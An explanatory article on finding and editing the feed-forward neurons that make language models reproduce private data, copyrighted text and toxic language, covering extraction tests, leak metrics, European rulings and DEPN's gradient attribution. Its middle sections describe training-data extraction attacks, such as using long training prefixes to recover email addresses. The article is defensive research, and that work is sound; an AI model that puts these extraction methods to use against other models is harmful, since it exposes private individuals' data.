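# Finding and editing the neurons behind private, copyrighted and toxic output in language models

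## How feed-forward layers reproduce training text

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training on a large amount of text teaches the model grammar and facts, but it also lets the model repeat some of that text exactly. Given the right opening words, it may produce a stranger's phone number or a page of a copyrighted novel. It may also produce abuse that doesn't match any particular page in the training data. Neuron-level editing methods are designed to remove such output without retraining the model. A developer looks for the few internal units that contribute most to the output, then switches them off or rewrites their weights.

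Most other remedies have to be applied before or during training. Developers can filter personal data out of the training text, delete duplicate passages, or train with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of any single document. These methods don't help when a model is already in use and someone finds that it recites an address the filter missed. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) make this criticism of deduplication and differential privacy in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*. Retraining without the document would work, but Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025) rule it out in *Private Memorization Editing* because a full training run costs so much. An output filter can block known strings, but anyone who has the weights can run the model without it.

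### What a neuron adds to the prediction

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. For each token position the model keeps a running vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, the residual stream. Each block changes the stream in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, through several parallel units called heads, and the feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. Both steps add their output to the stream and overwrite nothing, so Ruzzetti and colleagues can write its final state as a plain sum over the $L$ blocks:

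$$r_{\text{final}} = r_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \text{att}_l + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \text{ff}_l$$

Here $r_0$ is the vector for the current token before any block has acted. The unembedding matrix holds one vector $u_w$ for each token $w$ in the vocabulary, and the score of $w$ is the dot product $u_w \cdot r_{\text{final}}$. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Many models also rescale the stream along the way, but the sums here omit this.

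The feed-forward output is itself a sum. The layer has two weight matrices with a non-linear function $f$ between them, and for an input $x$ it computes

$$\text{ff}(x) = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

where $k_i$ and $v_i$ are matching rows of the two matrices. Each such pair is a neuron. Its activation $a_i$ is a single number that depends on the input, and its output vector $v_i$ stays the same whatever the input. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, roughly 36,000 in all. Many newer models add a third matrix that acts as a gate, so that $a_i = (x \cdot g_i)\,\text{Swish}(x \cdot k_i)$, where Swish is a smooth non-linear function. The sum keeps its form, but as Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) note in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, a gated activation can be negative, in which case the neuron pushes down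 the tokens that its output vector favours.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading this sum as a memory lookup. In this reading, the vector $k_i$ is a key that matches some pattern in the text so far, and $v_i$ is a stored value that favours tokens likely to follow that pattern. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and retrieved the 25 training prefixes that activated each key most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key, such as prefixes ending in "substitutes" or prefixes about television shows. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the actual next token of its key's most activating prefix up to 3.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.0004 per cent by chance, so a neuron's value is related to the next token but rarely predicts it. A typical input activated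 hundreds of neurons in each layer, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top token was one that no single neuron ranked first.

The direct effect of one neuron on one token can nevertheless be calculated exactly. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) shows that adding the neuron's output, $a_i v_i$, to the residual stream multiplies the probability of token $w$, before normalisation, by $\exp(a_i\, u_w \cdot v_i)$. This unnormalised probability rises if the exponent is positive and falls if it is negative. The neuron can also affect the token indirectly, because later layers take the changed stream as input.

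It is less clear whether individual neurons mean much in newer models. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compares neurons with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split a model's activity into interpretable features. Classifiers detecting properties such as sentiment reached 0.876 accuracy using the neurons of one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.879 using the autoencoder. But a randomly initialised network scored 0.837 on the same test, so the test is weak evidence that either is interpretable.

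### Three neurons and a phone number

Suppose that a training document gives Anna's number as 555-0172, and that the prompt is "Call Anna on 555-01". In a toy model the vocabulary has three tokens, "7", "4" and "pm", and the three coordinates of the stream are simply their scores. Before the feed-forward layer acts, the scores are (1.0, 1.2, 0.0), slightly in favour of "4". The layer has three neurons:

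| Neuron | Activation | Output vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) |
| 2 | 2.0 | (1.5, 0.0, 1.0) | (3.0, 0.0, 2.0) |
| 3 | 0.0 | (−2.0, 0.0, 0.0) | (0.0, 0.0, 0.0) |

The total is (4.5, 1.7, 1.5), and the softmax gives "7" a probability of 90 per cent. Neuron 2 causes the model to leak the digit.

Neuron 2 also helps predict ordinary text. On the prompt "The train leaves at 1", which could continue as "1 pm" or "14:00", the scores before the layer are (0.0, 1.0, 0.5). Neuron 1 is inactive, neuron 2 again has activation 2.0, and neuron 3 has activation 1.5, which cancels the unwanted increase in the score for "7". The total scores are (0.0, 1.0, 2.5), which make "pm" the most likely continuation, with a probability of 77 per cent.

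Two edits can stop the leak. The first, zeroing, sets neuron 2's activation to zero on every input. The second keeps the activation and changes the neuron's output vector from (1.5, 0.0, 1.0) to (−0.5, 0.0, 1.0).

| | "7" after Anna's prompt | "pm" after the train prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 90% | 77% |
| Neuron 2 zeroed | 42% | 37% |
| Output vector changed | 14% | 82% |

Zeroing stops the leak in the sense that "4" is now the most likely digit. But it also stops the neuron from promoting "pm", so the train prompt now continues with "4" too. Changing the output vector instead lowers "7" further, and the train prompt still continues with "pm". However, the neuron still promotes "pm" in the middle of Anna's number, where the probability of "pm" rises from 4 to 39 per cent. Edits to real models are less precise. The smallest GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens but only 768 coordinates for each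 token vector, so the vectors overlap and an edit aimed at one token's score changes others.

### Superposition

One should expect neurons to do double duty, as neuron 2 does. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to represent five features of the input in only two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Representing more features than there are dimensions or neurons is called superposition. The features can interfere with one another, but rare features seldom do because they seldom occur together.

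As a result, a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes one neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names, and notes that rare features are the natural candidates for such sharing. A phone number that appears in a handful of documents is a very rare feature. If the toy results carry over to real models, private strings are among the content least likely to have their own neurons, so zeroing neurons does the most damage to unrelated content in the case where a developer most wants to use it. Elhage and colleagues were unsure how far the results from their small networks apply to real ones.

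### A stored string and a broad tendency

The private part of a memorized phone number is the link between a particular prefix and a particular run of digits. Each digit is harmless by itself, and the model needs it for other phone numbers. An editor therefore has to start from the prefix and find the neurons that, on that input, make the next token of the secret more likely. The same holds for a copied passage, whose individual words are mostly ordinary. Success is easy to define in both cases because the model either completes the string or does not.

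Toxic language has no fixed prefix or continuation, but its vocabulary is recognisable, so an editor can look for output vectors that favour abusive or polite words across all inputs. In 2022, Geva and colleagues picked ten output vectors in GPT-2 that promote words such as "safe" and "thank" and held their activations at a high constant value. On 1,225 prompts chosen to provoke abuse, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5 to 30.8 per cent. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 21.7 to 25.3. A constant push would be useless against a memorised phone number, because it would make the same digits more or less likely in everyone else's number too.

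### The assumption that a few feed-forward weights hold the content

All these methods rest on the assumption that the content to remove is stored in a small number of feed-forward parameters. Feed-forward layers are the obvious place to look, if only because they hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights.

The best-known evidence comes from Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They gave BERT, a model that fills in blanks, prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They used a gradient-based score to find the neurons that contributed most to the right answer, and kept only those that recurred across different wordings of the same fact. That left about four "knowledge neurons" per fact. Zeroing them lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent.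 Zeroing a similar number of neurons chosen only because they were highly active lowered it by 1.5 per cent.

Dai and colleagues also tried erasing whole categories of personal information. For place of birth, they set the output vectors of 20 neurons to zero. Perplexity on birthplace prompts roughly doubled, from 1,450 to 2,996, while on other relations it rose by only 1.1 per cent. The effect was selective, but the high starting perplexity means the model already predicted birthplaces poorly. A 29 per cent fall in probability also leaves most of it in place. The answers were single words, so these experiments did not test recall of longer text, such as a paragraph of a novel.

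For longer texts, the evidence that feed-forward layers are responsible is more mixed. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, studied 442 passages that GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model, could continue exactly for 50 tokens after a 50-token prefix. They measured which weights had the largest gradients on an objective that suppresses these passages and preserves other text. Adjusting only the top 0.1 per cent of weights removed the passages at least as well as adjusting all of them, with less damage to other text, while adjusting a random 0.1 per cent was far less effective. The important weights were spread over many layers and components rather than confined to feed-forward layers. The most prominent component was an attention head in a low layer, which attends mainly to the rarest words of the prefix. Changing one distinctive word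 in the prefix could disrupt almost the whole recitation.

A model may recite a passage without having stored all of it. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) trained pairs of Pythia models from the same checkpoint on nearly identical data, but only one model in each pair saw a set of new passages, which were repeated during training. The other model still correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the first one recited.

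For the remaining tokens, Huang and colleagues copied internal states from the model that had memorised the text into the one that had not. A single transplant could make the second model produce the next one or two memorised tokens, but almost never four. In most layers, more than half of the successful transplants still worked when the second model's own weights did the processing. Only a few low layers, in both the attention and feed-forward parts, seemed to hold much information specific to the passages. As a result, a neuron-pruning method the group tested on GPT-Neo left passages partly recoverable. After pruning, the original prompt recovered 4 tokens of a passage on average, while the most successful of many prompts that began or ended at a different point recovered 14.

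*Reason to Rote* (2025) finds similar evidence in reasoning tasks with deliberately wrong training labels, where the circuits that reproduce the memorised errors appear to contain the circuits for solving the task properly. Separating memorisation from general ability may still be possible. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) splits weight matrices into directions according to how sharply a model's error rises when the weights move along them, and finds that memorisation and general ability rely on different parts of that range. However, these directions each involve many neurons, so the finding offers little support for switching neurons off one at a time.

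The newest work suggests that attention also plays a part. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, followed memorised sequences through the training of Pythia models and traced them mostly to the lower layers. Intervening on a small set of influential weights there, in both attention and feed-forward layers, stopped the finished model from reproducing them. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro switched off 729 of the 1,200 attention heads in GPT-2-XL without changing the feed-forward layers, choosing heads that the model did not need for predicting Wikipedia text. The model could then complete only 315 of the 5,590 sequences it had previously completed word for word from a 16-token prompt, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text improved slightly. Switching off a different set of dispensable heads also sharply reduced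 reproduction, so the text was not stored in a small group of heads.

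## Deciding what to remove and finding what the model reproduces

Before looking for neurons, a developer has to decide which texts to remove and what counts as removing them. Papers on editing use words such as "removal", "erasure" and "forgetting" for three different results: the model no longer outputs a text on the prompts that used to produce it, outsiders can no longer extract the text by any means they could reasonably use, or the weights no longer store it.

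### Three meanings of removal

Output on known prompts is the easiest to check, because the developer can run the prompts again. The result still depends on how the model picks tokens. In the toy example of Anna's phone number, zeroing neuron 2 left the leaked digit "7" with a probability of 42 per cent, behind "4". Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, would no longer produce the "7", but a chatbot that samples tokens in proportion to their probability would still produce it about two times in five.

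Protection against extraction has to cover prompts that nobody has tried yet. The developer must first specify what an attacker knows about the training text, how many attempts they can make, and whether they have the weights or can only send queries. Testers then attack the model. A single success proves that the text is extractable, but other attacks may still work after one fails. In the pruning test by Huang, Yang and Potts, for example, other prompts recovered far more of a passage than the original prompt did.

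No set of prompts can prove that a model's weights no longer hold a text, and nobody can yet read a passage directly from the weights. The natural alternative is to compare the edited model with one trained on the same data minus the text. Even that model need not score zero, since it can guess some of the tokens. Developers rarely have one, because training it takes as much compute as the retraining that editing is supposed to avoid. For research, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, released pairs of models at two sizes, 1 and 8 billion parameters. One model in each pair learned from a standard web corpus, and the other from the same corpus with book passages, biographies and test questions inserted.

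Hakimi and colleagues edit output vectors, aiming only to suppress a given continuation of a given prefix. They say this does not show that the underlying information has been removed.

### What regulators and courts ask for

European data protection law comes closest to the extraction standard. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, considered when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous and so falls outside the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The EDPB accepts that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer never meant the model to reveal it. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood that someone extracts that person's data directly from the model and the likelihood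 that someone obtains it through queries, deliberately or by accident, are both insignificant.

Regulators should judge both against all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time and available technology. They should also consider direct access to the model. A model that anyone can download may therefore need more resistance to attack than a model that only a company's employees can use. The board notes that some measures make personal data less likely to appear in answers to queries without reducing the risk from people who have the model itself. It also says that passing a test against a known attack is evidence of resistance to that attack only.

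This standard is hard for an editing method to meet because it covers the whole model. Deleting one person's phone number doesn't make a model anonymous if it still leaks someone else's. A model that fails the test is not automatically unlawful, but the GDPR continues to apply to it. If a developer trained a model unlawfully but then made it anonymous, the board's view is that the earlier breach should not affect whether running it is lawful.

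In November 2025, two courts disagreed on whether a model's weights themselves contain a copy of a work under copyright law. The Munich Regional Court (LG München I) ruled largely in favour of GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, and against OpenAI. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), concerns the lyrics of nine songs and the models GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The court held that memorised lyrics are a reproduction because they are physically fixed in the model and can be made perceptible again. GEMA did not have to identify a separate record in the model, because a work broken up into parameters can still be fixed there. A developer therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that a text is hard to locate.

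The court based its conclusion about the weights on the model's output. GEMA's lawyers had switched off web search and asked simple questions, such as what the lyrics or chorus of a named song were. According to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, the court found that the matching text was too long and complex to be a coincidence. The order separately prohibits reproducing the lyrics in the models and reproducing them in the chatbot's answers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. An edit that blocks the known prompts would help with the second prohibition but might do nothing for the first. The ruling is not final. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists it as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

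The same court has since gone further. On 31 July 2026, LG München I (2026) ordered the music generator Suno to stop storing six pieces of music in Germany "in the form of parameters or other data structures" in its model. GEMA had argued that Suno's safeguards dealt only with output and left the memorised music in place. For its evidence, GEMA entered the original lyrics, a title and a style, and repeated the same prompt up to 176 times for one song. By its own account, it then selected the output that showed the infringement most clearly. A developer who tries each prompt only once would be running a much weaker test.

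In London, Getty Images argued that Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion was itself an infringing copy. The court rejected this because the model does not store the protected works in its weights, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich*. The London and Munich rulings apply different national laws to different kinds of model, so they don't directly contradict each other, but a developer who operates in both countries can't rely on the London ruling.

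The guest post *Lost in (incidental) memorization* also objects to the Munich reasoning on technical grounds. It points out that the court relied on fragments as short as a 25-word chorus, while research traces memorised output to distributed representations and general language ability. The objection has some merit for short or formulaic passages. Putting the same questions to a model that had not been trained on the lyrics would settle it.

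### Prompting the model for its training text

Developers normally build the target list through training data extraction, in which they prompt the model as an attacker would and record which training texts it outputs. Ruzzetti and colleagues define their list as the set of pairs $(p, t)$ for which the prompt $p$ makes the model output the personal detail $t$. The list excludes details that appear in the training data but that the model never outputs.

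They use two kinds of prompt, following work by Jie Huang and colleagues in 2022. The first is the exact text that preceded the detail in the training data. If the model completes it correctly, it has memorised the detail. The second is a newly written sentence that names the person and asks for the detail, such as "Anna's phone number is". If the model completes this correctly, it has associated the detail with the person. An attacker needs only a name to write the second kind of prompt, but needs a copy of the original document to use the first.

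Prompts from the training text recover far more email addresses than prompts that only name the person. When prompted with the 200 tokens before each address, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J produced 537 correct addresses, 18 per cent of those it generated. Prompts with only the name never recovered more than 68 addresses from any of the three models Ruzzetti and colleagues tested.

GPT-J also gave more correct addresses when the prompt was longer, 476 with 100 tokens and 353 with 50. A likely reason is that a short prompt such as "please call me on" precedes thousands of different numbers, while a longer one probably includes a rare word that occurs beside only one of them. This would fit the rare-word attention head that Stoehr and colleagues found. A developer who made a list with 50-token prompts would miss at least 184 addresses that the longer prompts extract.

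In the Munich case, however, naming the work was enough to make the model reproduce it. The lyrics of a hit song appear on many websites, usually next to the title, and the court mentioned such repetition as one reason why a model reproduces a text. An email address may appear in only a few messages. Wei and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by inserting each text between 0 and 256 times, at random, into training corpora of 100 and 500 billion tokens. Memorisation depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the corpus, so a password that appears once is memorised better from a small corpus than from a large one. So short prompts that name the work are a reasonable test for famous texts, but they will miss much of what a model has memorised about private individuals.

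### Measuring how strongly a secret leaks

Extraction gives a yes or no for each prompt. It doesn't distinguish a phone number that the model ranks second among all possible numbers from one that it ranks five-millionth, although an attacker could find the first with two guesses. Exposure measures this difference. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DEPN*, define it for a secret $c$ drawn from a set $\mathcal{R}$ of possible secrets of the same form:

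$$\text{exposure}(c) = \log_2 |\mathcal{R}| - \log_2 \text{rank}(c)$$

To find the rank, the developer calculates the probability the model gives each candidate after the same prompt, then sorts the candidates from most to least likely.

A seven-digit phone number has 10 million possible values, and $\log_2 10{,}000{,}000$ is about 23.25. If the true number ranks first, its exposure is 23.25 bits, the maximum. If it ranks 1,000th, the exposure is 23.25 − 9.97 = 13.28 bits. At rank 5 million, halfway down the list, it is 1 bit, and in last place it is 0. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs.

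If every rank is equally likely, a model that knows nothing about the number has an expected exposure of $1/\ln 2$, or about 1.44 bits, rather than 0. Wu and colleagues measured a similar value for 20 phone numbers from the Enron emails, a large set of real company messages. A BERT model that had never trained on the emails had an average exposure of 1.58 bits, which rose to 15.74 after training on them. If these had been seven-digit numbers, 15.74 bits would correspond to a typical rank of about 180 out of 10 million. Greedy decoding would not reveal a number at that rank, but an attacker who could check guesses would soon find it.

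Exposure works only for secrets with a fixed form and a countable set of alternatives. Its maximum value depends on the form, so 13 bits is near the maximum for a four-digit PIN but not for a phone number.

Names have no such set of alternatives, so Wu and colleagues use the mean reciprocal rank. For each token of the name, they take the position of the correct token in the model's ranking of its whole vocabulary, and then average the reciprocals:

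$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\text{rank}(e_i)}$$

If a name has two tokens that rank first and fourth, the result is (1 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.625. A name whose tokens all rank first scores 1, the maximum. But the paper reports 1.21 for the model trained on the emails, so its scores for names cannot come from this formula as written. For whole private sentences, the group uses perplexity, where a low value suggests memorisation. Perplexity was 10.05 without training on the emails and 2.30 with it.

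For longer passages, researchers usually compare the model's output with the original. The strictest measure is exact match, which requires every token to match. BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation, allows small differences. It calculates the share of single tokens in the output that also appear in the original, does the same for runs of two, three and four tokens, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It then lowers the score if the output is shorter than the original. Scores range from 0 to 1.

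Hakimi and colleagues compare 20 tokens at a time and count a passage as reproduced if BLEU is at least 0.75. Suppose that one token in the middle is wrong. That error spoils one single token, two pairs, three triples and four runs of four, so the score is

$$\left(\tfrac{19}{20}\cdot\tfrac{17}{19}\cdot\tfrac{15}{18}\cdot\tfrac{13}{17}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.86$$

and the passage still counts. Two wrong tokens well apart in the middle bring the score down to about 0.71, which is too low. Errors at the end cost less, since they break fewer runs: the last four tokens can all be wrong and the score is still 0.78. In practice, then, the threshold accepts an almost exact copy, or one that goes astray near the end.

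### Checking that the model recites the text unaided

Generating text for every sentence in a large corpus would be slow, so Hakimi and colleagues first screened the corpus with a faster method called teacher forcing. The model receives a sentence from the training data and predicts the next token at every position in a single pass, using the correct preceding text even where its earlier predictions were wrong. The group used BLEU to compare the predictions with the true tokens in every run of 20 consecutive tokens, and kept the highest-scoring run in each sentence if its score was above 0.5. That run became the candidate passage, and the text before it became the prompt.

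Teacher forcing makes memorisation look more common than it is. Under teacher forcing, a model whose top prediction is right at nine positions in ten gets about 18 of 20 tokens right. When the model generates text on its own, each wrong token becomes part of the text it has to continue. If the errors were independent, it would reproduce all 20 tokens correctly only 12 per cent of the time ($0.9^{20}$), and after the first mistake it might diverge from the original text completely.

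The second stage therefore gave the model only the prompt and let it generate 20 tokens by greedy decoding. The screening had found 6,831 candidates for OLMo-7B, a model with public training data, among 10 million sentences from books and web text. Only 634 of them (9.3 per cent) reached the 0.75 threshold in free generation, and 336 of those matched exactly. The stricter threshold explains part of the drop, but most candidates fell far below it, with a median BLEU score of 0.148. The median candidate matched only the first two tokens of the original. Candidates from books passed more often (333 of 2,049) than candidates from web pages (301 of 4,782).

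The pass rates for three other models were lower still:

| Model | Candidates | Reproduced in free generation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 6,831 | 634 | 9.3% |
| OLMo-1B | 4,968 | 206 | 4.1% |
| SmolLM-360M | 18,051 | 776 | 4.3% |
| Llama2-7B | 130,413 | 7,132 | 5.5% |

Skipping this check would make almost any editing method look successful. Of the 6,831 OLMo-7B candidates, 6,197 did not meet the threshold even before editing, so a method that changed nothing could appear to have removed 91 per cent of the passages.

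The check can also be too strict. The prompts come from within a single sentence, so they are often much shorter than the 200 tokens that worked best for email addresses. The model might reproduce some of the failed passages if given a full page of context. Greedy decoding also tries only one output per prompt. The 634 passages are therefore a reliable set for testing an edit, but only a lower bound on what OLMo-7B can reproduce from those 10 million sentences.

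### What a target list misses

Developers can only search for leaks they have thought of. Email addresses, phone numbers and web addresses are easy to find in a corpus because they follow a pattern. A sentence that reveals someone's illness or affair may contain no such pattern, and whether it is private can depend on who wrote it and for whom. Ruzzetti and colleagues acknowledge that neither their method nor any other form of model editing can deal with such secrets.

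BLEU also misses paraphrases. It counts matching tokens, so a model that gives the same private fact in different words scores close to zero. In the Munich copyright case, the chatbot produced altered versions of the lyrics, and the order of LG München I against OpenAI expressly covers adaptations in the chatbot's output. A developer who lists only near-exact copies could therefore miss outputs that the order prohibits.

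A model may reveal personal information that its training data never states. Wei and colleagues inserted conversations into training data under random usernames, each written to fit a certain personality. They report that in early experiments, even small models trained on these chats indirectly revealed the speakers' traits. Such traits have no exact string to put on a removal list and no single prefix from which to start looking for neurons. Because the inserted texts are known, researchers can use these models to measure how many of the texts a search fails to find.

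The largest gap concerns models with closed training data. The company that trained the model can search its own corpus, but someone who downloads the weights cannot. Hakimi and colleagues could not search Llama2-7B's training data, so they searched a public substitute corpus, SlimPajama. Llama2-7B can produce the 7,132 passages in the table, but that doesn't show it trained on them. The list also cannot include texts that are in Llama2's training data but missing from SlimPajama. Ruzzetti and colleagues suggest filling the gap with membership inference, which estimates from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a given text. Someone must still supply the text to test, so this method can't find documents that nobody has thought to check.

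## Scoring neurons by gradient attribution and setting them to zero

Removing strings from a model by editing neurons requires a list of target strings and a score for how much each neuron contributes to each string. In 2023 Wu and colleagues introduced DEPN ("detecting and editing privacy neurons"), the first method to do this for personal data. DEPN estimates how much each feed-forward neuron raises the probability of a private string. The group calls the highest-scoring neurons privacy neurons, and DEPN sets their activations to zero.

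DEPN is now mostly a baseline for newer methods. Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Prune the Leaky Neurons*, found that it raised the perplexity of recent models on unseen text at least 26-fold. But *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons* (2025) still uses gradient scores like DEPN's, to separate neurons that contribute to leaks in every language from those that do so in only one. Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025), in *PATCH*, look for the circuits responsible for a leak instead of single neurons.

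### The probability of a whole private string

DEPN starts from a context $X$ and the private tokens $Y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ that belong in it. In the paper's example the context is "___ is a senior writer at ESPN.com" and the private tokens are the writer's name. The model is BERT, which uses the text on both sides of a blank. DEPN tries to lower the probability that BERT fills in every private token correctly:

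$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid X)$$

The score that Dai and colleagues used for knowledge neurons could handle only one token at a time, so it worked for "Dublin" but not for a phone number, whose probability depends on every digit. If BERT gives each correct digit of a seven-digit number a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole number is $0.9^7$, or about 0.48.

The product treats the private tokens as independent given the context, which is reasonable for BERT if all of them are masked at once. GPT-style models predict each token from the ones before it, so for these models *Mitigating Privacy Seesaw in Large Language Models* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) also makes the probability of each private token depend on the earlier private tokens.

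### Why a plain gradient fails

The direct way to measure a neuron's contribution is to set its activation to zero, run the model again and see how far the probability falls. BERT-base has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, so this would take 36,864 extra runs for every private string.

Using a gradient takes much less computation, because one backward pass through the model gives the slope of the probability with respect to every activation. The slope is how fast the probability would change if that activation changed slightly. Multiplying a neuron's activation by its slope estimates the neuron's whole contribution. The estimate is accurate only if the probability changes linearly as the activation falls to zero.

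Suppose the probability of a private token is $p(a) = \text{sigmoid}(4a - 3)$, where $a$ is one neuron's activation and $\text{sigmoid}(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$. On the private prompt, $a = 2$.

| Activation | Probability of the token | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.047 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.269 | 0.79 |
| 0.75 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.79 |
| 1.5 | 0.953 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.993 | 0.03 |

At an activation of 2 the slope is 0.027, so the plain gradient estimate of the drop in probability from zeroing the neuron is 2 × 0.027, or about 0.05. The actual drop would be about 0.95, from 0.993 to 0.047. The estimate is far too low because the curve has already flattened at an activation of 2, an effect known as saturation.

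Saturation is a particular problem when searching for memorised text. A string that the model recites reliably has a probability close to 1, where the curve is flat, so plain gradients are least informative for the strings the model is most likely to leak.

### Adding up the slopes

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a remedy called integrated gradients. Instead of using only the slope at the observed value, it averages the slopes along a straight path from a baseline to that value. For a single neuron with observed activation $\bar a$ and a baseline of zero, the score is

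$$\text{Attr} = \bar a \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar a)\, d\alpha = P(\bar a) - P(0)$$

where $P'$ is the slope of the probability with respect to the activation. The second equality is the fundamental theorem of calculus: adding up the slope along a path gives the total change. In the example the score is 0.993 − 0.047, or about 0.95, exactly the fall that zeroing would cause.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ equal steps:

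$$\text{Attr} \approx \frac{\bar a}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} P'\!\left(\frac{j}{m}\,\bar a\right)$$

Dai and colleagues use 20 steps, as do Wu and colleagues. For the example neuron, the slopes at activations of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2.0 add up to 9.38, and multiplying by 2/20 gives 0.94, close to the exact answer. About 96 per cent of the exact total comes from activations below 1.5, before the curve flattens. Real networks may behave less neatly, because the sum also includes slopes from the flat region. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) treats the idea that the steep region dominates as a hypothesis to test.

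Shaaban and Elmahallawy save work by scaling all the activations in a layer together. Each backward pass then gives slopes for all 3,072 neurons in the layer, so one private string takes 240 forward and backward passes (20 steps in each of 12 layers) instead of the 36,864 forward runs needed to zero each neuron separately. Read literally, the formula changes only one neuron along the path, which would take 20 steps to approximate a number that a single run with that neuron zeroed would give exactly. Dai and colleagues needed 13.3 seconds on average to find the neurons for a fact from nine prompts.

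With this shortcut, the scores in a layer add up to the effect of zeroing the whole layer, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. But an individual score may no longer equal the effect of zeroing that neuron alone.

Suppose, for example, that two identical neurons in one layer each have an activation of 2, and that the probability is $\text{sigmoid}(4(a_1 + a_2) - 3)$. Zeroing either one lowers the probability by less than 0.01, because the other keeps it at 0.993. Zeroing both lowers it to 0.047. Testing neurons one at a time would miss the pair, while the layer-wide path gives each a score of 0.48. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that, among methods that add up slopes along a single path, only the straight path always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values.

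The shortcut can also miss a neuron that matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, which are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assigns the entire output to the input with value 1, although setting either input to zero would reduce the output to zero. If two neurons combined this way to produce a leak, zeroing only the neuron with a score of zero would stop it.

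### Two slips in the printed formulas

The formulas in the DEPN paper don't quite match this derivation. For a neuron with observed activation $\beta$, the paper gives the score as

$$\text{Att} = \beta \int_0^{\beta} \frac{\partial P(Y \mid X, \alpha)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

Here the integral runs up to $\beta$ instead of 1, so it already equals the change in probability, and multiplying by $\beta$ again is a mistake. In the example it would give 2 × 0.95 ≈ 1.89, but a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1. The 20-step sum below the integral doesn't have the extra factor. Dai and colleagues print both correctly, with an integral from 0 to 1.

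Implementing the integral as written would multiply each neuron's true contribution by an extra factor, its activation, which can change the ranking. A neuron with activation 2 and a true contribution of 0.3 would score 0.6, ahead of one with activation 0.5 and a true contribution of 0.9, which would score 0.45. BERT's activations can also be slightly negative, and the extra factor would then reverse the sign of the score, making a neuron that promotes the secret appear to suppress it. The 2024 follow-up repeats the error.

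The other slip occurs when the paper extends the sum to several tokens. The printed formula adds up

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{P(y_i \mid X)} \cdot \frac{\partial P(y_i \mid X)}{\partial w}$$

at each step. This is the gradient of $\log P(Y \mid X)$, the logarithm of the string's probability. The gradient of the probability itself is the same expression multiplied by $P(Y \mid X)$, which the paper leaves out. For the example neuron, the result would be the difference in natural logarithms, about 3.04, instead of 0.95.

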